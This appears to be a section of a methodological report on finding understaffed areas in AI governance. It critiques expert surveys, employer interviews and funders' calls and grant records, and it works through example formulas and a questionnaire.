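The February 2026 survey went to attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism for leaders of work on existential risks. These risks threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of such an outcome before 2100 was 25%.

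The organisers asked whether the community working on these risks should direct more or fewer resources to each of several areas "on the current margin". Answers ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more or much more effort on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to improve the long-term future beyond avoiding catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, averaged −0.14.

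If answers typically differed from the average by about one point, the margin of error with 59 respondents would be about 0.26 either way, so the average of −0.14 for misaligned takeover would be hard to distinguish from zero. That average also combines two groups that disagreed. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected this later leaned substantially towards less. A funder with a firm view about how fast AI will advance should look at the answers from the group that shares it.

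In another question, 58 respondents chose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people. Because each respondent had at most three choices, the average sub-field could be chosen by at most 21% of them, so 15% is closer to the average than tenth place suggests.

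These sub-fields are also too broad to be candidate gaps. "Policy and governance" could cover nearly everything in this report, so someone would still have to find out which parts of it are understaffed.

### What critics said about it

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same group, and then polled them. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, the area that ranked first in the poll. He guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

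The selection process for an earlier Summit suggests how this could happen. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) explains that a committee of eight advisers chose some of the roughly 160 attendees, based on their work and how much they could help the others. The organisers also asked around 25 people to recommend less well-known colleagues. Guests chosen by a committee aren't a representative sample of a field, though this is a reasonable way to choose them for a conference, and Labenz and Thomson wrote that they weren't trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work.

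An organiser of the 2026 event accepted that everyone there was concerned about existential risk. Another reader replied that this missed the point, because other groups, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers, share that concern but disagree about what to do. An attendee thought that about half of the five groups the reader named had been decently represented. The attendee suggested that a better test of diversity was whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the majority view.

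The organiser agreed that some talks and popular memos had emphasised AI-enabled takeover, and that some people had read those memos before answering. But the organisers had soon started ordering memos by attendees' votes, and memos about this kind of risk got many votes. The organiser also thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data on this.

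The votes don't show whether the memos changed people's minds, since people may also upvote a memo they already agreed with. Comparing people's answers from before and after they read the memos would be more informative. A Delphi study makes this possible by keeping the first round of answers, which experts give before seeing anyone else's. A simpler solution is to close the survey before sending out any reading.

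The critic who objected to the invitations also found the phrase "on the current margin" confusing. Some respondents may have assumed that total effort was fixed, so that more on one risk would mean less on another. Others may have wanted every area to grow. Someone in the first group who answered "less" for misaligned takeover could have meant only that it already has more people than the other areas, not that the problem is unimportant.

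The averages can't show which interpretation people used, because even with a fixed total, the scores wouldn't have to add up to zero. For example, moving 20 people from an area with 500 to an area with 10 might count as "slightly less" for the larger area and "much more" for the smaller one.

The result for AI-enabled takeover is still good evidence that many people in this community think their colleagues pay too little attention to the problem. But the question covered only that community's resources, so we can learn little from it about the lawyers, election officials and civil servants who may be working on the same problem elsewhere.

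### Multiplying importance by tractability

O'Brien and colleagues asked more precise questions about technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They deliberately left out governance, so their rankings can't identify understaffed governance problems. The survey still shows what happens when researchers turn expert ratings into a formula.

Of the 515 researchers invited to take the survey, most of whom had written papers on the 105 areas, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated each area on two statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant,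 measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
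| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the area would have fallen to sixth. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. O'Brien and colleagues recommend treating the results as a rough guide. The broad pattern is more convincing than any one position. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities, while theoretical work on machine learning came near the bottom.

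The scores also make the size of the differences look better known than it is. Someone may strongly agree that an area would significantly reduce a risk because they are very confident of a modest benefit. Scores are capped at 5, even for an area that could prevent a million deaths, so the scale can't separate large benefits from enormous ones. The top area scored only 1.25 times as high as the fifteenth, but the real difference in value could be far larger, or the fifteenth could be more valuable.

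The researchers couldn't test whether respondents favoured their own fields, because the survey was anonymous. They tried to make any such bias similar across areas by asking people to rate only what they knew about. That helps if everyone exaggerates equally, but people in some fields may exaggerate more.

Some areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. For example, controlling access to AI models and making their interfaces harder to attack scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes. A low tractability score could therefore mean that $10 million is too little, rather than that the problem is hopeless.

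O'Brien and colleagues conclude that tests for dangerous capabilities get too little funding for their importance, and five respondents named a lack of money for top talent as the main obstacle. This is evidence of a shortage, but the survey didn't count the people or funding already in place. The answers are also old for a fast-moving subject. The researchers noted that reasoning models had raised new problems by the time they published the survey.

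### Combining opinions with a count

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, went a step further by counting existing projects. They interviewed five experts to draw up a list of possible projects in AI security, and 14 people at a workshop added ideas and rated the importance of each project. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each would take. Two researchers then searched public sources for serious projects already under way. The formula was

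cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

The last term works much like the 1/N rule. If three teams are already working on something, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the result. Adding 1 also avoids dividing by zero when nobody has started. But the formula counts projects instead of people, so a team of two lowers an area's score as much as a team of 50.

The ranking changed considerably when it accounted for effort and existing work as well as importance. The most cost-effective project was a public collection of AI security guidance, which scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness but only 8.75 for importance. Confidential computing, which protects AI models and data while a computer is using them, scored 42.73 for importance but only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. It was rated nearly five times as important as the guidance collection, so effort and existing projects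 together must have lowered its score by a factor of roughly 500 relative to the collection's.

The importance scores were also sensitive to individual answers. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect how the instructions had described each level. This allows much larger differences than O'Brien's scale, but it gives great weight to anyone who answers 5. If all 14 people at the workshop rated a project and one of them changed a 4 to a 5, the project's average would rise by 6.4 points, which is most of the 8.75 that the collection of guidance received.

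Several of the researchers also had a financial interest in the results because they worked for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI security. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop. Methods for auditing AI companies ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and specifications for top-level security testing ranked third. The researchers disclosed these interests in the report, and its independent reviewers checked specifically for bias. That is reassuring, but a funder should still check these rankings with someone who doesn't sell audits.

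Opinions and counts can also come from separate studies, as long as both use the same categories. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* compares the number of documents about each sector with expert ratings of how vulnerable the sector is to AI risks. Finance and health care had relatively few documents but high vulnerability ratings. General laws already regulate both sectors heavily, so they are candidate gaps at most.

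### Polling or reasoning back from the goal

An earlier survey by the think tank Rethink Priorities, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, dealt with governance directly. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people it thought knew about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 replied. The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, which asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", meaning goals more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a single project. In global health, for example, an intermediate goal might be to develop cheaper malaria vaccines.

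Rethink Priorities at first shared a summary of the results only on request. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link, but still expected readers to follow a policy on sharing its contents. The answers are four years old, so the survey is mainly useful as a model for a new one.

In the comments on *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023), LessWrong user johnswentworth doubted that polling is the right way to choose such goals. He argued that people should start from an end goal, such as surviving advanced AI, and work backwards to what it requires, then look for obstacles, criticise the plan and gather information about the available options. The main purpose would be to discover goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of, which averaging existing opinions does poorly.

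I think this is right about averages, but one person's reasoning can miss things. In the same discussion, johnswentworth dismissed work on how AI companies govern themselves, seeing no way for it to stop a company from building a dangerous model. Another commenter suggested that if a few companies adopt strong safety practices, courts may start to expect those practices of any reasonable company, and others may follow to avoid liability. A survey that asks for reasons can collect many such corrections from people who know different parts of the subject.

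Surveys can also support the kind of reasoning that johnswentworth recommends. Rethink Priorities asked respondents for their "theory of victory", meaning their overall plan for how humanity could manage advanced AI well. Someone could take the most common plans, list the steps each one requires and check who is working on each step. A step that several plans require but hardly anyone is working on would be a strong candidate for an understaffed problem.

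Surveys also create common knowledge, a benefit johnswentworth accepts. If most funders privately think an area needs more people but each assumes the others disagree, publishing their answers could lead them to act.

### A short questionnaire

A survey for finding understaffed problems should separate the judgements that a single question about priorities mixes together. It could go out with a list of areas such as "drafting of US federal legislation", and ask:

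1. Before looking at the list, which problems in AI governance do you think most need more people, and why?
2. Which areas on the list have you worked in during the past three years, and would you or your employer benefit from more funding for any of them?
3. For each area you know well, by what percentage would completely solving its problem reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years?
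4. If twice as many people worked on that problem for the next two years, what percentage of it would they solve?
5. How many FTEs do you think work on it now? Please give a low, middle and high estimate, and explain what they are based on.
6. Suppose ten experienced people join AI governance next year and nobody already in the field changes jobs. How many of the ten should work in each area, and why?

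Asking for percentages in the third and fourth questions lets respondents express large differences that a five-point scale can't capture. The percentages will be rough, so it is better to publish the range of answers than just an average. The results should also show how many people rated each area, with separate figures for those who work in it and those who don't. If only the people who work in an area think it is important, either they know something that others don't or they are biased, and their reasons may help show which.

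The fifth question helps to interpret answers to the sixth, though it can't replace a headcount. Suppose respondents would send six of the ten newcomers to draft federal bills because they think only 3 FTEs do so now, but a count then finds 30. The person running the survey should tell them the new figure and ask the sixth question again. If they still choose drafting, their advice no longer depends on a mistake about staffing.

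## Interviewing practitioners and employers

When someone says that an area needs more people, an interviewer can ask what happened the last time an employer tried to hire for it, which survey organisers usually can't do. Interviews take a long time and cover few people, so they are most useful for explaining possible gaps that another method has already suggested.

Interviews can reveal unpublished work. For example, GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions studies of how people might use AI to attack the electrical grid, commit cybercrime or carry out chemical attacks. GovAI worked on these studies during 2025 but planned to publish them in 2026. A count of its 2025 papers would have missed them, but a short conversation with the team would have corrected that.

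Interviews can also uncover needs that no job advert mentions. MATS Research found that some larger organisations clearly had room for more staff but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits. AISafety.com lists some projects as "seeking owner", but many other tasks without an owner are probably known only to the people who needed them done.

Former staff may be the only people who know why an earlier attempt at a problem stopped. In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, Linnik and Ismaili (2026) describe a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions. Someone there had to piece the history together by tracking down former colleagues one by one.

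### What employers have said

*Some talent needs in AI governance* (Clarke, June 2023) reports on interviews with a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted people to do policy development, which means working out what a government or company should do and how. Chances to get policies adopted had become more frequent, but few candidates could both judge whether a policy was a good idea and plan its implementation in detail. Think tanks and companies also wanted people who could build agreement among everyone a policy affects.

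A reader asked Clarke which countries these needs applied to, since someone highly qualified for policy work in the UK could be badly underqualified for it in the US or India. An interviewer should therefore record which country each reported need applies to.

Another list from 2023, based on one-to-one conversations with governance professionals, named five priority areas and the skills each lacked. Its author warned that the method wasn't rigorous, that the list probably favoured topics the author already valued, and that some omissions were deliberate. An area's absence from a list like this is not evidence that it has enough people.

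In late 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews with funders, think tanks, AI companies, safety organisations and government bodies. MATS chose them using its own knowledge of the field, and one person conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. The report describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and warns that fewer of the interviews were about governance.

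Candidates for governance jobs mainly lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Much of this knowledge is tacit, such as when to raise an issue, how to get something through a bureaucracy, and how to build relationships in both parties. Communication also mattered a great deal, because much of the job is explaining technical subjects to non-experts in meetings and memos. Successful candidates could work with people who disagreed with them and accept partial wins.

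Employers similarly told Clarke in 2023 that some junior researchers knew too little about how policymaking works. This agreement makes the finding more credible, though both studies relied mainly on people connected to AI safety.

Some employers may be turning away the experience they need. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* had worked in public health for over 20 years, mostly in government. They had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. If many employers think this, training more people in government won't fill the gap. This is one person's account, but it's a reason to interview applicants as well as employers.

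A commenter asked MATS Research whether anyone had checked how well the previous edition's predictions held up. The author replied that MATS hadn't formally done so, but his impression was that the predictions were "directionally correct".

MATS held 31 interviews for the earlier edition, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), but the interviewees' predictions about future needs didn't consistently agree, which left little to check. The report also concentrated on technical teams, so even accurate predictions would be weak evidence about governance. Interviewers can make a later check possible by asking for predictions with dates, such as whether a particular post will still be open in six months.

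### Many applicants and empty posts

GovAI reportedly had 1,300 applicants for its 2026 winter fellowship, a three-month research placement in London, but its *Winter Fellowship 2026* page gives no figure. GovAI's annual report gives a total of 18,000 applications for 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. That would average 6,000 for each of the three cohorts in 2025. The 1,300 may count only some of the applicants, or the 18,000 may include other programmes.

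Many people are interested in this work. GovAI hosted 81 fellows in 2025, about one for every 220 applications. Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2026*, which supports reporting and analysis on technology and democracy, received more than 2,200 applications for 10 places.

These totals somewhat overstate interest, because AI has made applications very easy to write. Linnik and Ismaili found that employers no longer treat a large number of applications as a sign of genuine interest. But even if nine in ten of GovAI's applications weren't serious, there would still be about 22 serious ones for each place.

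Experienced people are much harder to find. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, April 2026) draws on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, who said their hardest jobs to fill were outside research, such as programme management, founder and communications roles. Research adverts often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for other jobs often drew hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five met the main requirements. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* also lists managers, communications staff and policy engagement professionals among the people most in demand.

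So the field is short of experienced people and of places where beginners can gain experience. A funder who saw only the 18,000 applications might wrongly conclude that the field had enough people.

GovAI's results give some support to funding more training places. About 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship ends. But GovAI accepts a tiny fraction of its applicants, and many of the fellows might have found such jobs anyway.

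The number of qualified applicants also depends on what employers require. Topaz and colleagues counted only people who already knew a fair amount about AI safety and were strongly committed to it. Several of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, and one described a very successful hire who had started with no experience of the field. A commenter doubted that people could learn so quickly without far more individual mentoring than anyone provides. If the interviewees are right, employers could fill some posts just by no longer requiring prior knowledge of AI safety.

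### Working out which shortage it is

A good way to distinguish the four kinds of shortage is to ask why nobody is doing a particular task, then follow up on the answer. The answers below are invented.

| Answer | Likely shortage | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| "We wanted to hire the runner-up too, but couldn't afford it." | Money | Which funders did you ask, and what did they say? |
| "We advertised for six months and nobody was good enough." | Suitable applicants | Which requirement ruled out the most people, and could they learn it on the job? |
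| "We turned away good people because nobody had time to manage them." | Jobs, for lack of managers | Could you hire a manager from another field? |
| "I don't think anyone has looked into it." | People working on the problem | Who would know if someone had tried? |

The first reason an employer gives for not filling a job isn't always the real one. Five people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* described job adverts that bundled several unrelated functions. An employer might say that no suitable people applied for such a job when it should really be two jobs. Other employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk hiring the wrong person. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who seemed ready to advance, though another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. It therefore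 helps to ask employers what was wrong with the best candidate they rejected.

### How interviews mislead

Employers know about their own vacancies, which aren't the same as neglected problems. A commenter on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* said that asking existing organisations how many original thinkers they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The company will want one, even if the world needs ten more companies. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

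Many of the people MATS interviewed wanted dozens more researchers for their own projects. Interviews can therefore turn up many vacancies in a well-staffed area with several large employers, but they will turn up none in an area that has no employers.

Interviewees may favour their own work, as survey respondents do, and interviewers can also have interests. MATS Research trains researchers, and its report recommends ways to improve training. Topaz and colleagues announced a new programme for generalists in the same article that described the shortage of them. Linnik and Ismaili were trying to enter the field as generalists and initially thought it needed a fellowship for people like them. They followed good practice by disclosing this and asking mostly about the problem rather than their preferred solution.

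Interviewers who find people through referrals may reach only one social network. This matters especially in AI safety, where nearly everyone Linnik and Ismaili spoke to said or implied that employers mostly hire through personal connections. The head of one small research organisation said that hiring for operations was no longer a major problem, because a referral had filled the latest vacancy. But someone who matches candidates with many employers said that about half the jobs they filled in a year were related to operations. The head of the research organisation was probably right about that organisation, but would have been a poor guide to the rest of the field.

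### A protocol

Suppose a funder wants to know whether too few people are working on a common standard for watermarking AI output, the possible gap identified from the lists of open problems.

The first step is to choose interviewees from several kinds of employer, for example four each from government, companies, think tanks and funders. Officials could include those enforcing Article 50 of the EU AI Act, and the company group should include engineers who build watermarking into products. Alan Chan of GovAI, who had started engaging with the EU's code of practice on Article 50, is an obvious choice for the think-tank group. At least one person in each group should have left the work, because people who left can explain why a project stopped and have less reason to promote it.

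Many people won't reply. Linnik and Ismaili approached about 20 organisations and heard back from 12, but had only seven interviews and one written answer when they published. At that rate, getting 16 interviews or written answers would take about 40 invitations.

The interviewer could then ask:

1. What are you working on that isn't public yet, if you can tell me?
2. When did something last need doing on watermarking standards that nobody did? What happened as a result?
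3. Who else works on this, including people you disagree with or have never met?
4. Who has tried it before, and why did they stop?
5. Which related job has been hardest to fill, and what happened in the last hiring round?
6. If I could pay one experienced person for two years, but they couldn't work for your organisation, what should they do?

The second question is about a real event because people can easily call a problem neglected without checking. If nobody can remember a task going undone, the gap may not matter much. The last question makes it harder for interviewees to recommend their own project, though they could still recommend a friend's.

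**When to stop** depends on the answers to the third question. The interviewer should keep a list of everyone named and contact people on it, especially those whom other interviewees don't seem to know. If successive interviews produce 7, 5, 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0 new names, the list is probably close to complete for that network. Linnik and Ismaili stopped because they ran out of time, and acknowledge that they did too few interviews to reach this point.

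The list may still be far from complete for the whole area, so it is better to start separate chains of referrals from people who don't know each other, such as an official and an engineer. For example, the official's chain might lead to 12 people working on the standard and the engineer's to 10, with 4 people in both. The capture–recapture formula then estimates a total of 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 people, although the two chains found only 18. The estimate is very rough with so few names, but the gap is a good reason to start a third chain.

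**The interviewer and interviewee should agree on what may be published** at the start, and check again at the end, when the interviewee knows what they have said. The interviewer can label each note as quotable by name, usable without a name, or background only. GovAI held a discussion of the UK's place in international AI under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there. Removing a name may not hide someone's identity in such a small field, since only one person may fit a description like "a former official who worked on Article 50". Interviewees with security clearances may be unable to say whether a project exists, so their silence is not evidence that nobody is working on a problem.

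Anonymity also makes the results harder to judge. MATS promised it to everyone it interviewed in 2024 and published a collective view without attributing opinions to particular people or organisations. Reporting numbers by type of employer, such as "three of the four funders", protects people nearly as well and shows readers whether an opinion is widespread. Background-only notes can still help. An interviewer who learns in confidence that a team has already started on the standard can advise the funder to speak to that team before paying for another one.

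## Reading funders' calls for proposals and grant records

A request for proposals (RFP) is a funder's public invitation to apply for money to work on stated topics. The funder is offering its own money, whereas interviewees can recommend spending money on a problem without spending their own. Funders usually publish an RFP when they have money for a topic and expect too few good proposals without one.

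Some funders also publish calls to find out who already works on a topic. That was the first aim of *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, a call from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Similarly, the UK call described in the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* aimed partly to fund groups that the institute had "little awareness of". Such funders don't yet know how many people work in the area, so their calls can't replace a headcount.

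A call for proposals can also be a reason to look elsewhere. Michael Dickens, who searched for neglected projects for Rethink Priorities, skipped technical research partly because several funders had recently published calls for technical proposals. Since they were already looking for neglected ideas there, he was less likely to find one they had missed. A call is good evidence that the funder saw a gap at the time, but the gap may be much smaller after the grants are awarded.

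### The main calls of 2025 and 2026

The broadest governance call was the *Request for Proposals* on AI governance from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It covered six areas: technical governance, government policy, policies for leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis, which includes forecasting and working out how a catastrophe could happen. When the call closed, the foundation expected to give more to AI governance in 2026 but wanted its staff to spend more of their time finding and filling gaps themselves.

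That September, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Its earlier RFP had generally discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. Coefficient Giving now seems to think that some problems need a founder as well as a grant.

The UK AI Security Institute mostly funds technical work. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, supports research on stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions or designing systems that don't attempt them, according to its *Our priority research areas*. The institute's *Grants* describes two smaller programmes. The Challenge Fund covers safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, according to Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*. The Systemic Safety Grants concentrate on resilience, such as protecting financial markets and energy grids from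 AI failures. Resilience is the closest of these topics to governance.

The Future of Life Institute has paid for more work with the public. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* funded projects with trade unions, parents, artists and Buddhists, among others. Its later *Request for Proposals on religious projects* asked each applicant to propose moral limits on AI that nobody should cross.

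The AI Safety Fund gets its money from four AI developers and several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now manages it. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund's latest awards came from calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content. The fund issued those calls in late 2024 and announced the winners about a year later.

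Two newer calls come from other funders. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited work on how countries such as the UK, Japan, and Canada could make AI development safer even though the US and China lead it. Humanity AI (2026) invited American nonprofits to propose community-led projects on education, work, and the arts.

In this table, a dash means that the funder's announcement gives no figure.

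| Call | Money | Date | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Usually $200,000–$2m a year for a new grantee | Closed 25 January 2026 | – | – |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £27m in total | Launched July 2025 | Over 800 | 60 |
| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 each | Opened 5 March 2025 | – | – |
| AI Security Institute, Systemic Safety | Up to £200,000 each | Closed by March 2025 | – | 20 |
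| Future of Life Institute, power concentration | Up to $4m in total | Last round 31 October 2024 | – | 13 |
| Future of Life Institute, public engagement | Up to $5m in total | Letters due 4 February 2025 | – | 14 |
| Future of Life Institute, religious projects | Up to $1.5m in total | Closed 2 February 2026 | – | 16 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5m in total | Awards December 2025 | Over 100 | 11 |
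| Astralis Foundation, middle powers | About $10m in total | Closed 23 October 2026 | – | – |
| Humanity AI, open call | $10m in total | Opened 10 September 2026 | – | – |

The application figures show that many people want funding, but not which kind of shortage the field has. A topic is short of money if funders reject good proposals, and may be short of capable people if they reject bad ones. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives some evidence on this because it describes two stages of selection. The institute assessed every application on criteria including relevance, feasibility and the team's ability, kept only 101, and then funded 60 of those. Most applicants were rejected at the first stage, which suggests that strong proposals were fairly scarce, though a funder with twice the money might have kept more.

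### Comparing the topics

Here is how the topics overlap, including those in two more technical calls, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* and the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*.

| Topic | Calls that invite it |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI systems | Coefficient Giving, AI Safety Fund |
| Cooperation between countries | Coefficient Giving, Astralis Foundation |
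| Interactions between AI agents | Cooperative AI Foundation, Foresight Institute |
| Legal research | Coefficient Giving, Future of Life Institute (power concentration) |
| Society's resilience to AI | AI Security Institute (two programmes) |
| Public engagement | Future of Life Institute (two calls), Humanity AI |
| Concentration of power | Future of Life Institute |
| Winning legislators' votes for a bill | None |
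| Staff for regulators | None |
| Keeping AI out of nuclear command | None |

Several calls on the same topic can show that it is less neglected than another method suggests. Hardly any of the documents in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* mention interactions between AI agents, which makes the topic look neglected. But two funders invited research on it in 2026, and two of the AI Safety Fund's 11 awards concern groups of agents. There may still be too few people writing policy on the subject, but technical research on it has funding.

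The three topics with no call need different explanations. Regulators get their budgets from governments, so their absence from philanthropic calls is almost no evidence of whether they are understaffed. Funders may cover nuclear command under their nuclear programmes instead of their AI programmes. The Future of Life Institute, for example, lists both militarised AI and nuclear war among its concerns.

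Some work to win votes gets funded, even though no call names it as a topic. The parents' project in the Future of Life Institute's engagement programme includes pushing for AI safety legislation. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, partly to engage with legislators and regulators. Someone who read only the calls would miss both grants, so it is important to check the awards too.

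### From grants to staff

Many foundations publish a database or list of their grants. These records can provide a rough headcount for an area:

FTEs the grants can pay for = grant money per year ÷ cost per FTE per year.

The cost per FTE should include everything an organisation spends, such as rent and travel as well as salaries. The best way to calculate it is to divide the total spending in the organisation's accounts by its number of staff.

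One example is unofficial talks about AI risks between experts from different countries. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two 12-month grants, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. The Future of Life Institute also funded a dialogue between the US, China and the EU on military AI through its engagement call. The list of awards doesn't include amounts, but the institute expected to give each project $100,000–$500,000 for up to three years. Suppose this one received $300,000 for two years.

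The simplest calculation divides the total of the three grants by a typical cost per FTE. The grants total $750,000, so if an FTE costs $150,000, they pay for 5 FTEs.

This is too high for two reasons. First, the grants cover more than one year. If both Packard grants started mid-year, half of each falls in 2026, which is $150,000 from the first and $75,000 from the second. Half of the other grant, $150,000, also falls in 2026. The total for the year is then $375,000.

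Second, international meetings are expensive. An organisation that pays for flights, venues and interpreters might spend $300,000 per FTE instead of $150,000. At that cost, the grants would pay for $375,000 / $300,000 = 1.25 FTEs in 2026.

Under the 1/N rule, one more person would be four times as valuable with 1.25 FTEs in the area as with 5. But neither figure includes people whom other foundations, governments and universities may pay to work on similar dialogues. The next step would be to ask both organisations who else funds them, then search for other dialogues.

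**Searching by category can miss grants.** The Packard Foundation filed its 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and its 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A search of only the governance category would miss two-thirds of the money. Searching for the names of organisations already on the headcount list is safer.

**Grant dates are often vague.** The Cooperative AI Foundation gives only the first and last year of each grant. One grant of $150,974 for "2024 - 2025" could have lasted anywhere from a few months to two years, so the amount per year could be as little as half the total. The list can also be incomplete. After the foundation updated it in July 2025, it still lacked four grants made that year.

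**Regranting can lead to double counting.** One of the Future of Life Institute's power-concentration awards went to the Center for AI Safety to prepare its own request for proposals on safeguards for AI models that anyone can download. If the center then passes on money from the award, someone searching a database could count the same dollars twice, once in each organisation's records. Counting money only where someone spends it on staff avoids this.

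A project can also get several grants from one funder. Organized Intelligence, a faith-based project in Utah, appears in both the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* and the awards from its later religious call. These may be separate grants, so both amounts could count towards the funding total, but they went to one project.

**Records of general support grants often list no topic, because the recipient can spend the money on whatever it likes.** In 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave general support to CARMA, which does research and advocacy on reducing risks from advanced AI. The grant record doesn't show how much went to, say, international agreements. The best estimate comes from how CARMA's staff divide their time.

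Comparing the number of people that grants could pay for with a headcount can help identify the kind of shortage. If grants could pay for 20 people in an area but a count finds only 8, the organisations may be struggling to hire or may have received the money recently. If grants could pay for only 5 and the count finds 20, somebody else is paying the rest, and it is worth finding out who.

Grant totals could also improve some estimates that people already use. In the summary of his review, Dickens writes that getting AI safety measures adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research. He bases this on "quick estimates" and says he made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into each. A few weeks with the grant records could show whether the true figure is closer to 3% or 30%.

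### Why a topic may be missing

A call reflects the funder's view of what matters. Coefficient Giving excluded governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks, while Humanity AI chose education, work and the arts. A project to protect musicians from AI imitations could therefore look well funded in Humanity AI's call and neglected in Coefficient Giving's. The funders disagree about the problem's importance, but both could be right about how many people work on it.

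Funders also exclude some projects for practical reasons. Coefficient Giving preferred to leave projects costing under $200,000 a year to other funders. At $150,000 per full-time equivalent, most one-person projects fall below that threshold. Work on a problem that needs only one specialist could therefore go unfunded even if the foundation considers the problem important.

Legal limits affect advocacy in particular. The Future of Life Institute didn't let religious projects use its money for lobbying, as US law defines it, or to support political candidates. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call ruled out lobbying, attempts to influence legislation and all political activity. US tax law also penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying. A foundation may leave such work out of its calls because its lawyers objected, and individual donors may be paying for it instead.

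Sometimes a funder wants to support an area but has nobody to assess the proposals. In a 2023 online discussion, a reader complained that Open Philanthropy didn't seem to fund the main groups doing public communication and advocacy on AI. An employee replied that the foundation was quite keen on such work but had needed time to hire people who could learn about the opportunities and start making grants. The employee also said they were personally excited about more projects than they thought the foundation should fund, partly because it wasn't always the right funder.

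The lack of grants for communications work was not a judgement on its value, and a complaint about that lack would now be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's engagement call followed in 2025, and *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani 2026) reported that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI. Someone who wants to work on communications in late 2026 needs to know which kinds of communications work this money isn't funding.

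### When a few funders dominate

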